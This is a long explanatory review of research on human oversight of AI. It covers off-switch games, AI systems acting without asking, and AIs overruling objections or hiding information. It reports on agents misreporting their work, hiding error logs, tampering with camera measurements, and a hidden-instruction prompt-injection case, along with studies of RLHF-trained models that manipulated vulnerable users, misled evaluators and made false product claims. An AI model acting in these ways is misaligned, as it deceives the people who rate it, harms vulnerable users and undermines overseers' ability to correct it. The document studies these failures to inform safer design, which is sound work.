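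The 10% error rate and the loss of 50 are invented, so the example can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen. But it illustrates a kind of failure that the theorems about deference don't cover, because both the off-switch theorem and Milli and colleagues' result assume that the AI's beliefs about people's preferences are correct, given its evidence. Human error may be less of a problem than errors in the AI's model of people. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that an AI can cope with irrational people if it knows exactly how they are irrational. Someone replies in the same discussion that removing every error from such a model is impossible without fully simulating human minds.

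Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another design that doesn't rely on uncertainty, in which the AI has no preference about how long it runs.

### Private knowledge

Even an AI with the right goal and a correct model of people may act without asking because it knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the AI and the person each see only part of the situation. In the game, both want the same outcome, and the person is perfectly rational.

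In the paper's main example, an AI has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
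| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with version 1.0 would lose 1 on average by approving, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 would gain 2 on average, so they approve. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.

The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. The person answers as before, and the result is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 7/4. The AI could achieve at most 1/2 if it never asked, while the two would achieve 2 if they could share everything they knew.

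Asking selectively also changes how much evidence an objection provides. When the AI always asks, the person objects to one of the two harmful combinations and one of the two harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an objection is no evidence that the code is harmful. Objections are still useful because they prevent the loss of 5 and fail to prevent only the loss of 1. When the AI asks only about modern code, the person objects in the harmful case and approves in the harmless one, so every verdict is correct. However, legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0, where it does minor harm that nobody had a chance to prevent.

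Garber and colleagues prove a more general result in Proposition 4.3. If the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, there is a best policy in which the AI always asks. In the reverse case, where the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, there is a best policy in which it never asks, because it can work out how a rational person would answer and act on that. Both results hold even if neither the person nor the AI knows the full situation.

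An AI that has fully learned people's preferences is in this position, unless people know something else that it doesn't. The hospital's agent would still have a reason to ask the radiologist about the old scans if the radiologist alone knew that a patient's treatment depended on them.

Telling people more does not always lead the AI to ask more often. Garber and colleagues show this with a second example, in which the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

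| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always asking, which gives an average result of 1. If the person can see the full number, always asking would give 7/6, but the AI can get 4/3 by running type A immediately and asking only about type B.

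The person who sees only the first digit refuses when the number is 1.0 or 1.1, which prevents the loss of 2 from type A. The person who sees the full number refuses only at 1.0 and approves at 1.1 to gain 3 from type B. Asking this better-informed person about type A would therefore block a gain of 1 without preventing any loss. In this example, people end up better off with more information, but they judge fewer of the AI's actions.

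One remedy is for the AI to tell people what it knows. If it can communicate everything relevant, always asking them is again a best policy. But if it can choose from only a limited number of different messages, adding one more possible message can change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Most descriptions of a long plan are limited in this way because they leave out much of what the AI knows.

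Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty, the game lasts one round and the person is rational. In their examples, an AI that acts without asking produces more of what it and the person are both trying to maximise. They caution that this quantity may leave out some of what the person cares about, so the best policy in the game may still be undesirable. They also leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice. *The Oversight Game* describes their finding as directly relevant to overseeing AIs that are more capable than their overseers.

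### Overruling a mistaken objection

An AI that overrules a mistaken objection can do some good. Few people, for example, would want a self-driving car to obey a toddler. But a misaligned or mistaken AI, like Carey's faulty one, can also calculate that going ahead is better than obeying. People who see only that the AI has ignored them can't tell whether it is faulty or well designed.

The hotel example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose Rob's range is −10 to 60 and Alice has the testers' error rates. If Rob's beliefs are correct, a rule that he must always ask and obey leaves Alice about 0.7 worse off per booking. Now suppose there is a chance q that Rob's model is badly wrong and the booking would leave her 50 worse off. Alice would object to 13.6% of such bookings, so the rule would prevent an average loss of 6.8 per booking when the model is wrong. The rule is worth having if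 q is above about 9%, or above about 0.5% if a mistake would leave her 1,000 worse off instead of 50. A strict rule can therefore be worth having even when the human is a poor judge, if the possible harm is large.

Rob can't be relied on to estimate q. An AI whose model leaves out the possibility of its own error will set q at zero and see the rule as a pure loss. Someone else has to estimate q, perhaps from the AI's record on decisions where mistakes did little harm and people could check the results.

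An AI may also have more to lose by obeying humans when it interacts with other AIs. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) examines whether AIs that would each defer to humans when acting alone still defer when they act together. If each of two AIs expects that the other might act without asking, waiting for a human could mean losing an advantage, so both may act early. A rule that binds only one of them could then put that AI at a disadvantage.

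Milli and colleagues would eventually like robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but they recommend designs that err on the side of obedience until robots have much better models of people.

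## Harms that people are not shown or cannot recognise

An AI that always asks people to judge its plans and always obeys them can still cause harm if they approve a harmful plan. Most of the judges described so far missed dangers because they were hurried, bored or too trusting. But careful and honest judges also miss harms when they can't tell a harmful plan from a harmless one by anything they can see or understand.

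At the hospital, this could happen in four ways. The agent's description might not mention that the old scans have no second copy. It might say "scans more than five years old" when the command is set to five months. The agent might switch off the archive on Monday because the originals are still on the main server, then delete the originals on Thursday because the archive has copies. Or the description might be complete and correct, but with none of the judges knowing that doctors need a ten-year-old scan to recognise a slow-growing tumour.

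### Four kinds of unseen harm

The simplest case is a harm that the description leaves out. In an example from *HARP* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in groups, a user asks the agents to transfer $3,875 between two accounts. The agents send the money to a different account, then tell the user in their final message that it went to the right one. Someone who judged the agents by that message would have no reason to object.

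A description can also be accurate but too coarse to reveal a harm. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent must choose the right subgoal and fill in the details of each command correctly. People who approve a plan usually see only the subgoals. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who had Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

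People can miss an agent's errors even when they see a list of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent that lists its steps. One task was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts gave a wrong result, mostly because the agent had not scrolled to the appetizer section of a page. A list of steps doesn't show a step that the agent skipped. In another task, the participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when it had added only two.

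Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a list detailed enough to reveal such errors overwhelms people, while a summary can hide the errors. They then tested a new display on 12 people, who found errors faster with it. But the participants' judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of steps, and judging each step separately doesn't reveal it. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document and then sends an email. Each step is safe by itself, but if the document contains passwords, the agent can leak them in the email. The bank transfer also went wrong gradually, through small deviations. One agent saw evidence that the customer was a medium risk but reported a low risk, and another changed an expiry date in the customer's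 identity check. The misleading summaries led to the transfer being approved.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot inspect every step in a long chain of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky and reversible an action is. A person deciding at one of these points may still approve a step that looks harmless but completes a harm prepared much earlier.

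A judge who sees everything may still lack the knowledge to interpret it, as the paediatricians of 1970 did. *RLHS* (2025) similarly distinguishes between people who don't see something and people who mispredict its later consequences. A fuller description may be enough for the first group, but the second needs better evidence or a colleague who understands the problem.

### Why silence suffers more than objection

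Missing information makes a lack of objections less reliable as evidence of safety, but it has less effect on how reliably objections indicate harm. Suppose that descriptions reveal the harm in 70% of harmful plans, and that judges object whenever they can see a harm and never otherwise. Every objection is then correct, but 30% of harmful plans still pass. If 2% of all plans are harmful, a plan that draws no objections still has about a 0.6% chance of being harmful. Adding judges can't lower that chance further unless a person, or another AI acting as a critic, gives them more information.

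*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real reviewers that shows a similar pattern. The paper describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

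The researchers showed each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked them to judge six safe and six unsafe requests. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the published approval rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an objection | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
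| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 5.7 | 0.48 |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 5.4 | 0.37 |
| The same facts, with the overall effect spelled out | 75.8% | 14.2% | 5.4 | 0.28 |

An objection was about equally strong evidence of harm with every display, because reviewers who saw more objected to more unsafe requests and also to slightly more safe ones. Approval became about twice as strong as evidence of safety when reviewers saw more. If 2% of requests were unsafe, the chance of harm after an objection would be roughly 10% with any display, while the chance after approval would fall from 1.2% to 0.6% when reviewers saw more.

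Each display had only 20 reviewers, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Spelling out the overall effect did not prevent every mistake. When a violation depended on a link through several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest displays.

Missing information can also cause false alarms, as when the hospital's agent doesn't mention an archive copy. But an agent that learns to win approval is rewarded for including reassuring facts and leaving out worrying ones, so the information it omits is more likely to be bad news.

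### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which an imagined AI protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a high-security vault. A prediction model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

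Suppose one plan stops a robber from taking a diamond, while another lets the robber take it and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal. The two videos are identical, so people will approve both plans, however carefully they look. The AI searches for plans that look good on camera, so if tampering is easier than stopping a skilled robber, it may well find the tampering first.

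More cameras would make tampering harder, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. Christiano and colleagues also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) represents the vault as short computer programs with three measurements: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber leaves behind a rock as hard as a diamond, and the code meant to protect the diamond has tampered with the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is safe even though it is gone.

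Since the model can predict what the camera will show after the tampering, it must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple situations where they know the answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

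Two very different reporters would give the same answers in those simple situations. The "direct translator" translates what the model represents into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. If nobody could detect the tampering, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator fits those answers better because it reproduces the mistakes.

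The Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An AI might keep track of what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of a diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Translating between those two descriptions is easy, but other translations may not be.

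### Training on what people see

The vault is a thought experiment about a very capable AI, but ordinary training can create the same incentive. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF under partial observability, where the judge sees only part of what the AI does. Some of the work may happen out of sight. The judge may also lack the time or capacity to assess all of it, as *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes. The judge then rates what they believe happened, so training rewards the AI for how good its work looks.

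In the main example, an agent installs the driver for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for calculations. The judge sees only a log, which always shows a successful installation. But the agent can suppress error messages so that the log shows no sign of a failed one.

The driver is worth 1, and a working copy of CUDA adds 10. A visible failure to install CUDA subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts 6. Suppose the installation works half the time. Suppose also that when a judge sees a log that mentions only the driver, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 6 = −5, and that it never tried, which is worth 1. The judge then values this log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. A log that shows the failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so it looks worse to the judge than the log that mentions only the driver.

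| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors unless the judge is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure. It does so even though the judge would prefer to see the errors. Lang and colleagues call the result "deceptive inflation", meaning that the AI looks better than it otherwise would and people overestimate it more. The term doesn't imply that the AI intends to deceive anyone.

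A more suspicious judge creates a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but this judge values stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation and showing any errors is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly, so training favours the worse option because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification": the AI gives up true value so that people underestimate its performance less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

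A judge who trusts an AI too much can also reward it for doing nothing. In another example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add the NumPy package. A successful installation of NumPy normally leaves the same log as no attempt. If installation would work half the time, and proving success carries a small penalty because it clutters the log, training favours skipping NumPy once the judge is more than 30% confident that a log with no mention of NumPy means it was installed.

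The main theorem, Theorem 4.5, states that these are the only ways in which training can go wrong in this setting. It assumes that what happens fully determines what the judge sees. If training then favours behaviour that is not truly the best, and the best behaviour does not look best to the judge, the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best. The reason is a simple identity:

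apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The favoured behaviour appears better than the best behaviour but is actually worse. So people either overestimate it more than they do the best behaviour or underestimate it less.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader would reward.

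### Modelling the judge's limited view

In these examples, the training method wrongly assumes that the judge sees everything. Lang and colleagues also tested a method that is given what the judge sees and what the judge infers from it, and uses this to work out the true values from the ratings. In four simulated cases, this method found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary training never found it.

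The correction works reliably when only one set of values could have produced the ratings. In the NumPy example, the ratings of other logs determine the value of installing Python and then stopping. Combined with the rating of the ambiguous log, that gives the value of a quiet success.

Ambiguity remains when different values would produce identical ratings. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks both equally likely, the AI can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings, which is 10. Each is actually worth 10, but the ratings would be the same if a success were worth 0 with errors showing and 20 with errors suppressed. An AI that settled on those values would hide errors, because it would expect 8 from an attempt that hides them and −1.5 from one that shows them.

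More ratings of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. In the simulated case where CUDA installed successfully half the time, the corrected method still produced behaviour that hid errors. When the success rate was 10%, it found the best behaviour despite the ambiguity, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

Where there is no ambiguity, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But someone still has to specify what a judge would believe after seeing each possible log, and these beliefs differ from person to person. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), explains that the guarantee of learning the right values no longer holds if the assumed model doesn't cover the judge's real beliefs. Judges would be better off if they could ask the AI what happened out of sight, but this is the vault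 problem again, which Lang and colleagues described as unsolved in 2024.

### Hiding information for people's benefit

Training on a partial view can teach an AI the wrong goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI with the right goal would ever hide anything. In the paper's games, the AI and the person want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what that is, and each may see only part of the situation. An action counts as interference if it gives the person less information than another available action that is otherwise equivalent.

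Such an AI often does better by revealing errors. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only when CUDA works and gets 0.5 on average. The AI therefore turns logging on. The log helps the person make a decision here, whereas in Lang and colleagues' example the person used it only to rate the AI.

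An AI may have a reason to hide information from a person when it knows something that it can't tell them. For example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software. It does best by leaving the incompatible versions off the list, even though this hides true information about what is available. The AI no longer has this reason if it has no private knowledge or can tell the person everything it knows.

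How informative the shorter list is depends on what the person knows about the AI. If they know that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one best solution never involves interference in this broader sense, which considers the AI's whole rule for choosing what to hide. But that solution may require people to send the AI information through an unnatural code.

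An AI may also interfere with what a person sees to learn what they want. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the AI will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics chips. The AI can make one of the person's two options look like a graphics machine and see which they pick. It has no such reason to interfere if the person can tell it their preference and it can share what it knows. The reason also disappears if the person acts optimally, but this could mean using their choice between two ordinary machines as a coded message about graphics machines.

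Human error provides a reason that communication doesn't remove. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary shows which setting is right, while the full manual also shows how much it is worth. For a person who errs less when more is at stake, under the same kind of model as in the off-switch game, the results are:

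| What the person reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Full manual | 73% if the right setting is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |

The AI should therefore show only the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any level of error in this model, there is a game in which the AI does best by interfering, even though neither the AI nor the person has private knowledge. The result depends on people becoming careless when they learn that little is at stake, and the gain in this example is small.

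In simulations, an AI could hide some of five products from a person who then chose one. When the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, which amounted to making the choice itself. When the person was more rational, hiding too many products kept the choice from drawing on information that only the person had.

Under the theorem, an AI has no need to hide private knowledge if it can send messages of any length without penalty. In practice, reading takes time and people may misunderstand what they read, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even when an AI can send text. People can still form accurate beliefs if they know the AI's rule for deciding what to show, but the hospital's staff would rarely know it. If their agent lists three storage options, they can't tell whether it left out options that would have damaged the scans or options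 that would have made its plan look bad. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing AI systems that disclose when they withhold information and let users override the withholding.

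## How an AI can influence the people who judge it

An AI that needs approval can get it by improving its plan, but also by changing the people who judge the plan. It might reassure them, flatter them, or alter what they believe and want. Suppose a calm member of the hospital's staff approves a certain plan 70% of the time and a worried one 40% of the time. If 20% of the staff are calm, the plan's approval rate is 46%. If the agent opens with a soothing message that leaves 80% of them calm, the rate rises to 64%, although the plan is exactly the same. In general,

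expected approval = sum over the judge's possible states of (chance of that state, given what the AI does) × (chance of approval in that state)

Training on approval rewards an increase in either factor. The soothing message may work just as well for a harmful plan, and would then lower the panel's hit rate. The AI need not intend this, because training makes any message that happens to earn better ratings more common.

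Feedback gaming means getting good ratings by influencing or misleading the rater instead of by doing better. Hiding an error message from a log is a mild form. The evidence for more serious forms ranges from simulations to an incident involving real people.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

The most alarming results come from the least realistic experiment, reported in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, to please simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the model to respond more as it had in the first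 group and less as it had in the second, then repeated the process with the updated model.

They chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A problem such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit in users who would welcome that |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which always fails because of a technical error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
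| Advice | A question about whether to do something harmful for the first time | Encourage it, if that leads to better ratings later in the conversation |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with harmful opinions |

In one conversation, a user who had received an organ transplant was thinking of skipping a daily dose of the drug that prevents rejection. The trained model suggested taking a break from it. The user did so and reported feeling wonderful, and the model congratulated them. A user asked to rate the model at that moment would rate it highly, before the harm occurred.

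Training made harmful behaviour much more common in all four settings. In the therapy setting, it reached 100% on the most dangerous topics with vulnerable users, meaning those who reward harmful responses. Training also made problematic behaviour significantly more common in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

### Targeting a small minority

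Most real users would not reward a chatbot for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues mixed vulnerable users with others who gave harmful responses low ratings. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with a memory feature keeps. The vulnerable users' profiles mentioned traits such as following suggestions without question. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

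An average rating would not reveal that an AI gives harmful encouragement to vulnerable users and honest advice to resistant ones. Suppose, using invented ratings, that resistant users rate honest advice 7 out of 10, while vulnerable users rate it 5 and harmful encouragement 9. The average would rise if the AI gave vulnerable users harmful encouragement instead of honest advice.

| | Share of users | Rating if everyone gets honest advice | Rating if the model targets vulnerable users |
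|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant users | 98% | 7 | 7 |
| Vulnerable users | 2% | 5 | 9 |
| Average | | 6.96 | 7.04 |

The average rating goes up slightly, so a developer watching it would see a small improvement. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If the developer broke down the ratings by type of user, the group that the model harms would appear to be the group it had helped most.

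When a model fits its responses to each user, the users who would object to a harmful response never receive it, and those who receive it approve. This is worse than a low hit rate because adding more users of both kinds would not help. Each would still judge only the response fitted to them. Disapproval from many people can be informative only if some of them see what the AI tells the others.

The model did not need an explicit description of a gullible person to identify vulnerable users. In one variant, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than it had with the original profiles. In another variant, the model had no profiles, and the users' opening messages revealed little about them. It struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but could do so easily after two.

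Targeting is less precise when the model has little information about the user. When both kinds of user began with identical messages and half of all users were vulnerable, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with resistant ones. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the mix of users, and arithmetic suggests why. If only 2% of users were vulnerable and the rates stayed the same, the model would have about 13 harmful conversations with resistant users for each one with a vulnerable user. Bad ratings from the resistant users would then probably train the behaviour away. A model can exploit a tiny minority only if it can identify the members fairly reliably, for example through a memory feature or a long conversation.

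Paid annotators are harder to influence, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output and can learn only the tricks that work on the average annotator. The hospital's agent, however, deals with the same ten people every week, so it could learn that one of them stops objecting when a plan mentions the budget and that another never reads past the first paragraph.

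### Why the safeguards disappointed

Anyone outside the conversation could see that a chatbot shouldn't recommend heroin to a recovering addict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, read the conversations and try to remove harmful ones from the training data. They tested four versions of the filter. One scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and another used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

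In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings. The model instead learned to nudge users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users then had no failed booking to complain about. The filter often let these nudges through, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding an error was deceptive. This result fits MacDermott's warning about training against a detector.

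The filter was better at detecting harm in the therapy and political settings, and the conversations it left in the training data were mostly harmless. But the model could still learn to behave harmfully, apparently by generalising from borderline cases.

The researchers also mixed standard safety data into the training. This reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when such data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. These scores were already a poor guide to harmful behaviour. Training on user feedback often left them unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests contained nothing to identify a vulnerable user, so they could not trigger the behaviour.

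Asking the model for its reasons gave little protection either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, quotes a model planning to make quitting sound like a bad idea and to leave out the negative consequences. The training did not directly reward this written reasoning, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but a judge who relied on it would have been misled.

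It is unclear how much of this would happen with real users. The booking tool failed every time, and the researchers built the advice setting so that harmful actions led to better ratings. The conference version, published the following year as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, limits its claims more carefully to these simulated settings. The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a model to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists, but it can't show how large such a group is among a real chatbot's users, or how they would rate harmful advice.

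### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after RLHF. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

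RLHF raised people's approval of the answers but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The hit rates in the table come from Wen and colleagues' figures for how often people accepted a wrong answer. An evaluator who was only 50% confident in a wrong answer counts as having objected to it.

| Task | Rise in approval | Hit rate before RLHF | Hit rate after RLHF | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
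|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the second row, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the passage model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones. Depending on the task, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

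The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the later version's inventions were more plausible and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, and afterward wrong programs often passed all the tests the students wrote. In one example, the later program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one, but looked correct to its evaluator because it passed every test the evaluator tried.

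*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) raises a serious objection to these results. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

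They then repeated the training with full passages, a newer model that could fit them, and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model and the instructions but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from restoring the missing text. But the run with shortened passages didn't reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the choice of model or the instructions must also have affected the first result.

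Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected only the first of the three setups in the table. They did not retrain the model that used the second kind of reward, although its reward model had the same blind spot. They also did not retrain the programming model, though they found that its training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They did not ask people to judge any of the new answers, so we don't know whether the 28% that were still wrong are as convincing as the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study, or much less so.

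Even if they were just as convincing, people might be better off overall. Suppose that evaluators accept 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, the rates behind the first row of the table. If 51% of answers were wrong before training and 28% afterwards, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%, even though people would catch a smaller share of the errors.

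The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis considerably weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But a model that learned to get high scores from a reward model without access to the passage still became better at convincing people who had the passage but little time. That seems a fair warning about any training in which the source of the reward can't check the facts.

### Selling products that lack the feature

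Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Machine Bullshit*, using an AI shopping assistant. The assistant knew some or all of the features of three products, while the customer saw only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers controlled whether the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. They then compared the assistant's claims before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate satisfaction.

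| What the assistant knew about the product | Said it had the feature, before RLHF | Said it had the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was about 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature for a product that had it as for one that lacked it. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely. If half the products have the feature, a customer who heard the claim could be 88% sure it was true before RLHF, but only 59% sure afterwards. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

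Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that its claims no longer reliably reflected those beliefs, so it did not seem to have become confused about the products. They call this indifference to the truth "bullshit", after an essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

The assistant also paltered more, meaning it misled people with statements that are literally true, such as describing an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. A judge who checks only whether each sentence of a plan is accurate will miss paltering. In a statistical model of customers' decisions, paltering did nearly twice as much damage after RLHF as before and became the most harmful of the four tactics studied.

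The figures on paltering are less certain than those in the table. Another language model decided which statements counted as paltering, and people who tried to classify the tactics often disagreed. On two broader sets of questions, RLHF increased the four tactics by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. The models were small and are now old. But the incentive to mislead is still clear, because customers who rate the assistant before trying the product will rate a false promise as highly as a true one.

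### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

User feedback contributed to at least one failure in a widely used product, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

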